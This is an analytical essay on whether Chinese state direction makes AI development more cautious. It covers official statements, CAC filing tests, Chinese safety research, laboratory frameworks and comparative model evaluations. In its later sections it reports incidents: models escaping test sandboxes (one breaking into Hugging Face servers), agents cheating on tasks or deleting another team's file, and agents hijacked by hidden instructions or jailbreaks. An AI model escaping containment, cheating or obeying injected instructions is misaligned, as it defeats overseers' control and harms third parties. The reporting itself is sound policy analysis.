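# Does state direction make China's AI development more cautious?

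## How does the Chinese state direct AI, and what has it said about safety?

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of China's AI development, and private companies build most of the country's leading models. Some analysts think the party's direction makes development more cautious, because the state fears losing control and can order any company to stop. Others think it makes development less cautious, because the party mainly wants political control and fast adoption.

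The dispute also matters outside China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Derek Thompson (2026) describes a common argument among Americans who discuss AI safety: the United States should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson adds that many people in the industry who defend American strategy this way begin by admitting they aren't experts on China.

State direction means that the party and government steer AI through plans, funding, rules and pressure, whoever owns the developer. Nationalisation goes further, with the government owning the developer or running the work itself. A safety culture is an organisation's habits in handling danger, such as reporting faults, heeding bad news and stopping work when a test fails. Official statements are decent evidence of what leaders want subordinates to think they care about, but poor evidence of these habits.

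Official Chinese statements about AI safety can be ambiguous because one word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security", and in official use it includes the security of the regime. An official who promises AI *anquan* may mean a model that stays under its operators' control, a network that resists hackers, or a chatbot that avoids forbidden political topics. Matt Sheehan points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that senior leaders talked for years about AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and that the context suggested national security and sovereign control more than technical safety. A narrower concern is frontier risk, the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It includes loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

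### Who builds the models and what the state can do to them

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth among 189 models. DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, followed in August with V4 Pro, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) treats these three companies as China's leading AI developers. All three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. Alibaba and Tencent also build large models.

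Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best known of the state-backed bodies working on AI, and in 2024 Sheehan counted it among the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research. At that time, university groups did much of the Chinese work on frontier safety and the leading companies published little of it, so most of the researchers studying the risks were not building the strongest models.

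The mildest way the Chinese state directs AI is by publishing plans. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that the country would become a global leader in AI by 2030. Its current campaign, AI+, aims to spread the technology through the economy. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe the early AI+ as closer to a rallying cry than to a policy with assigned duties. It still had an effect, because local officials compete to show that they are responding to the central government. Liaoning, a province in the north-east, responded with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027.

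The state backs its plans with money. Chinese governments at various levels created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 plan directed this existing funding system toward AI. State-owned enterprises and local governments are also AI customers. They rushed to adopt DeepSeek's R1 model after it appeared in early 2025, some while deep in debt.

The state can also pressure companies without using an AI law. From 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. State entities also took board seats in some technology companies. According to reports collected by Singer and Sheehan, authorities in Zhejiang province screen DeepSeek's prospective investors and have told headhunters not to approach its staff, and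 some employees have handed in their passports. These are the most intrusive measures on record against a leading Chinese developer, and they protect secrets and talent. There are no reports of officials taking measures this intrusive over what a DeepSeek model might do.

The agencies with these powers have different priorities. Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, says two of them favour control: the Ministry of State Security, which is the civilian intelligence service, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and generative AI services. It says the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology favour speed. Both are central to AI+. The division is less clear in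 practice. For example, the industry ministry co-issued the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the CAC supervises the committee that writes China's main AI safety framework.

### The statements in order

The texts cited as "what China says" differ greatly in authority, though accounts often treat them alike. The Central Committee, a few hundred senior officials, adopts the party's reform programmes at its plenums. The Politburo, about two dozen of those officials, leads the party between plenums. Ministries and standards committees have much less authority than either, and journal articles are not binding.

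The statement that AI must always remain under human control recurs at all these levels. It first appeared in September 2021, when an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology put it into a set of ethical norms, which Sheehan describes as soft law from a single ministry. In October 2023 Xi Jinping, the party leader and president, adopted it in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles for other countries to endorse. Weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risk at a summit in Britain. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Sheehan notes that Chinese officials also attended because they feared exclusion from international rule-making.

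In July 2024, the Central Committee called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation of its Third Plenum decision, which set out the reform programme for the following years. Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The clause commits the party to building such a system but names no agency, deadline or type of model. It appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. Sheehan infers from this placement that the drafters had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

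The official guides that followed differ in how far they address frontier risk. The party's explainer, which accompanied the decision, listed AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not explicitly mention frontier risk. An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to addressing it, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for controllable general-purpose models.

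In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges, Singer and Sheehan report. A study session is a seminar for the leadership, so the remark carries Xi's authority but is not a Politburo decision. The warning alone did not require anyone to act.

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from a much lower level, the standards committee TC260, which published version 1.0 in 2024, version 2.0 in 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Lee understandably attributes the Framework to the CAC, but the CAC's notice, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), says TC260 issued it under the CAC's guidance. The drafters it lists include two research bodies, one of them the CAC's own data and technology centre.

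Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, before version 3.0 appeared, was the fullest statement so far by a Chinese leader. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi asks countries to put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays under human control. He also objects to "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American export controls. Near the end of the Chinese text, he says that the faster the technology moves, the more promptly governments must perfect their measures against loss of control.

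Xi's only numerical pledges were to help developing countries: 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. On safety, he said that China was continuously improving its laws and ethical principles, but he gave no date or test. Two days later, the state news agency Xinhua made clear that the speech was not a call for restraint. *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability* (2026) says that trustworthy AI is no shackle on development.

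The same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Slips Out of Control?*, a commentary published on the website of the party journal *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (2026) called this an example of where America's market-led approach leads. Zhong reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk, and urged leading companies everywhere to proceed prudently, but ruled out responding by refusing to develop or use AI.

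Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called on AI companies to slow frontier development. Prashant Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay the same weekend on six principal risks from AI, including one to the political regime. Lee notes that Chen put political security first and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology.

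On Monday the 14th, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the Americans by saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Many people took this as a dismissal of AI risk. But in the Chinese report by Wu and Cao (2026), *Foreign Ministry: Spreading AI Threat Narratives Serves No One's Interests*, Guo speaks of various kinds of "threat narratives", which could refer to stories about dangerous machines or about a dangerous China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had combined the call for a slowdown with the argument that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo did not offer a slowdown under either reading. The exchange supports the argument Kyle Chan made two weeks earlier in *How China Became Climate-Pilled* (2026),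 that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, as they came to see climate change.

TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on the same day. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate itself, with systems that improve themselves recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human foresight and control. The American executives had been saying something similar. A page later, the committee calls promoting AI innovation the "first task".

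The Framework is guidance, so a developer does not break the law merely by ignoring it. CCTV News's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) explains that government writes rules and standards and monitors risk, while companies build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Two years after version 1.0, China still lacks routine specialist testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' guardrails, a significant gap that Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, conceded in the same report.

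On 16 November 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that it might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also says that the essay may represent the journal's own view and that it does not call for a slowdown.

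Qing's proposals are much more modest than the warning. Qing's sentence on what governments should build repeats Xi's July sentence almost word for word. Qing recommends that international work start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That is a slow approach if human survival may be at stake. The editors still kept the survival passage intact in an extract that *Qiushi*'s website ran on 27 November, in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

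### Four ways to read the record

In 2024, Sheehan judged that concern about frontier risk was becoming a higher priority for China's leadership. Official language has since fit that judgment very well. Xi adopted a phrase from one ministry's advisers, and the vocabulary has grown more specific, from "human control" to recursive self-improvement and misaligned goals. Sheehan also proposed a harder test: whether the state would create or strengthen institutions for frontier safety, and whether it would make those institutions' evaluations part of the requirements for developers.

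The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up to test models. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible. Lee thinks the frontier-risk community as a whole has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Both views could be right, since a government can support a body without giving it enforcement powers. Singer and Sheehan mention no power to inspect developers or delay releases. Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay both praise another new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but don't mention CnAISDA, which is weak evidence that it is not central to policy.

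In their 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan instead see a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control and pursue growth when they feel technologically behind, then tighten control when they feel strong.

| Period | How leaders saw China's position | Leading agency | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up; growth around 6.5% | Ministry of Science and Technology | Heavy investment, little regulation |
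| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong in AI; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | CAC | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | CAC, with the economic planners rising | Softer final rules on generative AI |
| From early 2025 | Strong after DeepSeek, with a weak economy | Unsettled | Content labelling; closer watch on DeepSeek |

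The clearest support is the 2023 generative AI regulation. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) proposed requiring developers to guarantee that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly, and Baidu and others lobbied quietly. The July version was milder, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, was listed as its second signatory.

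The pattern fits content rules and corporate discipline, but it fits the safety statements much less well. Xi's initiative of October 2023 and the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 both date from the period when leaders felt behind and were relaxing other controls. Their concern about frontier risk therefore seems to vary independently of their desire for control, and a tightening in the next few years would not by itself show that the state had become more cautious about dangerous models. The cycle also implies that a government that felt it was losing the race would be tempted to relax whatever safety rules it had. Sheehan quotes a saying common in party circles that expresses this thinking: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

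Lee argues that China's main debate is about control versus speed, whereas Americans debate safety versus speed. In this account, the party's immediate fear is that the spread of AI will weaken its command over information, data and social order. Chen's essay is strong evidence for this, as are the state's adoption targets. Under AI+, the State Council wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and no safety statement contains a target of that kind. Lee also finds little sign in public military doctrine that any group favors restraint.

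TC260's preface and Qing's essay are hard to square with Lee's reading, because both discuss self-improving systems with goals of their own, which are not a problem for censors or salespeople. Lee published in September, before the essay, and accepts that frontier risk has a place in Chinese policy. The reading still holds as a claim about which concerns carry weight. Lee's sharpest question, whose control Xi means when he says that AI must stay under human control, also remains open.

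The China Media Project, a research group that studies the party's language, goes further and argues that the party puts political security first. Chen's ordering of the risks supports this reading, as do the CAC's early safety assessments of algorithms, which targeted forbidden content. The Third Plenum clause is evidence against it, because the Central Committee placed the clause among disasters and biosafety. Audience may explain some of the difference, since Xi was speaking to foreign delegates and Qing was writing about global governance, while Chen was addressing China's own security system. But it would go too far to say that talk of frontier risk is mostly for foreign audiences, because the plenum decision is a domestic programme and Chinese companies are the obvious users of the Framework.

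None of the four readings settles whether confidence in the state's power makes officials careful or complacent. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report by Lily Kuo carried by The Straits Times, says Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it off, blacking out the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. A leadership that believes this has less reason to demand caution beforehand. But this response would have limits, because Beijing cannot recall an open-weight model that people abroad have already downloaded. Qing Yuan does not share this confidence, and writes that no country's safety controls or emergency response can cope with these risks alone.

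## Do the rules make Chinese developers more careful?

Under China's 2023 generative AI rules, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the CAC before launching a service that could sway public opinion. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. TC260 set out the tests in February 2024, and the main ones are now in a national standard.

### From training data to filing

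A company in Beijing that wants to train a model and offer it to the public starts by checking the training data. Staff sample each source before collecting from it, and if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, they must leave that source out. They check again after collection, then filter what remains with keywords, software classifiers and human readers. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries.

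Next the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. Another 500 cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. Without this last test, a developer could pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics.

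The company then sends its self-assessment, keyword list and question bank to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the model with their own questions before the file goes to the CAC in Beijing for a decision.

| Category in TC260's list | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
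| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violating individual rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical answers |

The 31 risks don't include loss of control or help with hacking or biological weapons. In its 2024 document, TC260 does ask developers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test questions or pass mark for these dangers. The rules also exempt a company that uses a model only internally, which matters for frontier risk because a model could do damage inside a company before the public sees it.

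*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. According to the interview, China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."

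A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want a future AI law to make developers guard against catastrophic loss of control, but the newsletter says it is unclear whether China will pass a comprehensive law at all.

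There is no public record of the CAC delaying a release over frontier risk. This is fairly weak evidence that it has never done so, because the CAC announces which services it has approved but not why it held others back. Still, a company could pass every numbered test without showing how its model behaves when it controls a computer.

Chinese agencies do respond quickly to dangers in products people already use. In early 2026 large numbers of people in China installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that operates a user's computer. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and in March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. TC260 drafted a guide to installing,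 using and removing it. These responses came after the software had spread, whereas the filing system at least requires a check before release. Adding frontier risks to that check would be easier than creating a new one, but the state hasn't added them.

### Who does the safety research

Concordia's reports on the state of AI safety in China provide the most useful running count of Chinese research on frontier risk. Concordia works with Chinese laboratories and wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the institutions it assesses. This gives it access that most foreign analysts lack, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the people it writes about. That could bias its judgments more than its paper counts, since it publishes the list of papers it counts.

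*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) is the second edition of a Concordia report first published in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It counts safety papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It includes only work on large models or on AI for scientific research, so it leaves out many safety papers about smaller systems. The count averaged nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven.

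Concordia also named 11 key research groups. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three of the papers. The October 2023 list had 13 groups, and the number fell because Concordia adopted stricter criteria. It removed five groups, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four. Most of the 11 were in universities. The others included Shanghai AI Laboratory, a team at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, so some of the safety research counted as Chinese came from an American company.

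Concordia published further editions in 2025 and July 2026, and the count kept rising. Its database shows 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a podcast host's visit. The same account says output started at a couple of papers a month in 2023, but the 2024 edition gives 6, so the growth was probably closer to ninefold than to the larger multiples that the lower figure implies. Nathan, the host, estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce anywhere from 50 to a few hundred papers a month.

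The growth is real and has coincided with rising official interest. But we can't tell from a Fudan University paper whether a developer like Moonshot would stop a training run. The 2024 edition also found that industry associations' safety projects dealt mostly with content and data security, and that there was little research on how frontier models work internally.

### What the laboratories promise and publish

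Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to showing what a state-backed developer does differently. Its framework with Concordia calls for stronger safeguards and restricted release when a model crosses a "yellow line", and for suspending development or deployment when it crosses a "red line". In the lab's first round of tests, in 2025, no recent frontier model crossed a red line. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five dangers, including hacking, strategic deception and self-replication, and adds tests of agents that change for the worse as they expand their own memory.

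No leading private Chinese developer is known to have published anything as extensive. The laboratory also has more influence on standards because its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. But the laboratory's red lines do not bind private companies.

Private firms have made promises instead. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. These included testing models before release and being more open about safety practices. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on agents. Both sets are voluntary, so what a company publishes about its safety practices is better evidence of its conduct than whether it signed.

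Chinese developers have a mixed record of publishing safety information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, credited Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the American company xAI with sharing more about how they assess risk, though the reviewers thought disclosures across the industry still fell short. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results of its own on the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or refusal of dangerous requests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks but has not published the results. That may be better than not testing, but outsiders can't tell how hard the tests were or whether DeepSeek would have acted on a bad result.

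Some companies have also begun to stage their releases, giving some users access before others or holding back the weights for a time. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American governments' testing institutes reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot released the weights anyway. By late October, Concordia's newsletter had reported that Kimi had curbed cyber offence, which suggests that developers can correct some problems after release, though not in copies already downloaded.

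### How the models do in tests

The Chinese state also tests models itself. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, assessed 15 coding models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. *AI Safety in China* reports that most of the coding models CAICT examined lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. CAICT anonymises most of its results, so customers can't avoid the worst models and the companies behind them lose little.

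CAICT relies on companies to register for testing. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. In a late 2025 report, it had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. This view, from people who run tests, is more relaxed than the one in the *Qiushi* essay a year later.

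Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform* covers 15 developers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest risk index rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low. Those for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell for hacking, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biology. The sharp rise in loss-of-control risk came from an American model, xAI's Grok.

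In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform weeks earlier, so changes in scoring may explain some of the increase.

The best-known figure against Chinese models comes from a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times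 more likely than the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI's work was politically commissioned, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced it as proof that "American AI dominates", but the gaps are too large to be explained by presentation. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. Given the filing tests, one would expect roughly this result, a model that is unreliable about malware but readily repeats the official line, though training on Chinese text could produce the second habit without any rule.

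The 12-fold figure describes one DeepSeek model from 2025, although people often quote it as if it described Chinese AI in general. By contrast, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also withstood more rounds of custom-made attacks than other open-weight models, although fewer than the closed American ones. Its other results were worse. It refused most plainly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

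The test set-up favoured the American models, because CAISI ran them through their makers' services with extra filters on, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 might have scored differently on Z.ai's own service.

### The Kimi K3 incident

On 7 August 2026 the American company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, during an evaluation of its hacking skills. The model reached the internet and looked up the answers, but it didn't attack anyone. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said Kimi lacked the guardrails to prevent this, according to *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in The Straits Times.

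Frontier ran the test itself, using free software from Britain's AI Security Institute (Insurance Journal, 2026), although early accounts made it sound as if Kimi had escaped from the British government. The institute rejected Frontier's account of a flaw in the sandbox and said that users have to configure the software themselves, according to QbitAI's *Kimi K3 Has Lost Control Too* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment for National Business Daily's *Kimi K3 "Jailbreaks" and Copies Answers from GitHub* (2026).

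OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had themselves reported escapes in the preceding weeks that ended in attacks on other organisations' systems. Moonshot's failure to report this one is weak evidence that Chinese developers are less open than American ones, because Frontier was testing a publicly available model and Moonshot may have known nothing about the incident until the announcement. Its refusal to comment afterwards is a better reason to criticise it.

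American models also cheat on tests. The British institute checked five OpenAI and Anthropic models, and all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Frontier's announcement describes only one episode, so it can't be used to compare rates.

### Why the models might differ anyway

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison that gives reason for caution about explaining a model's behaviour by its country. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and testers repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

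InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's two models differed by more than OpenAI's and xAI's did, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were those from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse.

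The Nvidia result points to open weights as one explanation. A company that runs its own model can add filters, watch how people use it and fix it quickly, but it gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights, whatever its government wants. Concordia found open-weight and closed models about equally safe in 2025 except in biology, though, so open weights can't be the whole explanation.

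Differences in capability complicate the comparison, because a weaker model may be easier to fool but is also less able to do harm. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Huawei chairman Eric Xu has wondered whether Chinese models are advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans, and has suggested that developers may need to speed up before they experience them. If Xu is right, a low number of incidents involving Chinese models would be weak evidence that their developers are cautious.

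However, capability does not fully determine how secure a model is. Gray Swan ran a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that failure rates differed sharply and did not simply follow capability, so developers' choices may also matter.

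Those choices take money and time. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, not much for a company trying to match OpenAI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry working around a shortage of computing power. Computing power used for safety tests is unavailable for training. Competition is also intense. *Red Lines* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, and a company that delays a release for more testing can expect a competitor to release a system in the meantime.

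An ideal study would hold all these things equal and vary only the state's role. Nobody has done one, and it would be hard to design because state direction may itself affect those things. For example, if Chinese companies publish their weights partly because officials encourage open-source AI, comparing only open-weight models would hide part of the state's effect. Some apparent effects of Chinese policy may instead result from American export controls, which limit the supply of chips.

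## Does state control prevent accidents or hide them?

Nobody has isolated the state's effect on AI, so both sides of the dispute rely on evidence from China's older industries, which have had decades of accidents and reforms.

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) is the best-known version of the pessimistic case. In it, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, both then at the Center for a New American Security, wrote that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China." They argue that China is rushing to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that a challenger usually takes more risks than the country in front. They also blame censorship. Officials suppress news of disasters and falsify death tolls, so the public has little reason to fear new technology and little chance to demand reform, and business owners get away with loose safety habits. Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster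 amnesia". They argue that officials also hide problems from their superiors to protect their careers, so a problem that could have been fixed early becomes a catastrophe. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections".

They anticipate the objection that China regulates AI more than the United States does, and answer that much of China's legislation only keeps companies obedient and competitive. The CAC's filing tests mostly support this. Their evidence on attitudes is weaker, because an optimistic public doesn't necessarily make engineers careless. They cite a 2022 survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

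### Which disasters did the state cause?

The Soviet state designed, owned and ran the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and it controlled what the public heard afterwards. Drexel and Kelley open with this example, which fits their argument well. But nuclear accidents aren't limited to authoritarian states. In *Wenzhou Crash Shows the Dangers of China's Nuclear Power Ambitions* (2011), Tu and Livingston point out that three of the four leading nuclear economies had by then suffered a major accident: the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan.

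The gene-editing case fits less well. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly altered human embryos, producing the first gene-edited babies. Drexel and Kelley say he expected praise in China and at first received it, until foreign outrage made the government change course. He later went to prison. National ambition may have encouraged him, but Drexel and Kelley give no evidence that officials ordered or knew of the experiment, so the case is mainly a failure of oversight.

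The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled, so the outbreak can't be counted as an accident that the state caused, but the delay in responding can. The first recorded case was in December 2019, and China did not acknowledge that the virus spread between people until 20 January 2020. By then, seven million people had left Wuhan, according to Drexel and Kelley. Authorities also harassed and detained doctors and journalists who tried to spread information. The government had covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months and then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat, yet officials still suppressed bad news. Any claim that the Chinese government would hear promptly about a dangerous AI model has to account for this failure.

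Drexel and Kelley also cite the Great Leap Forward, in which Mao Zedong's orders led to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people. State direction plainly caused that disaster, but the circumstances were very different from those of a modern technology company. Their cases are much better evidence that officials conceal accidents than that state-driven haste causes them. Because Drexel and Kelley chose only failures, their cases also can't show how often China runs dangerous technology safely.

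### The reply from aviation and nuclear power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Dennis Li test the claim about AI accidents in a study accepted for publication in January 2026. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that scholars usually credit safety in high-risk industries to democratic institutions, a free press and an active civil society. China lacks these, and its technology may outpace its regulators, as happened in India before the Bhopal chemical disaster. One would therefore expect it to have a bad safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. Instead, Ding says, China "often leads the world in a lot of these metrics."

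China reports strong safety records in aviation and nuclear power. In *Strengthen Behavior and Discipline Construction of Aviation Safety Staff* (2021), the Civil Aviation Administration of China reported 124 months of safe operation, during which airlines carried 4.62 billion passengers. The ten-year rate of passenger deaths had fallen to zero. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was helping India, it held China up as a model. In nuclear power, a 2019 Chinese government white paper reported no event at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale.

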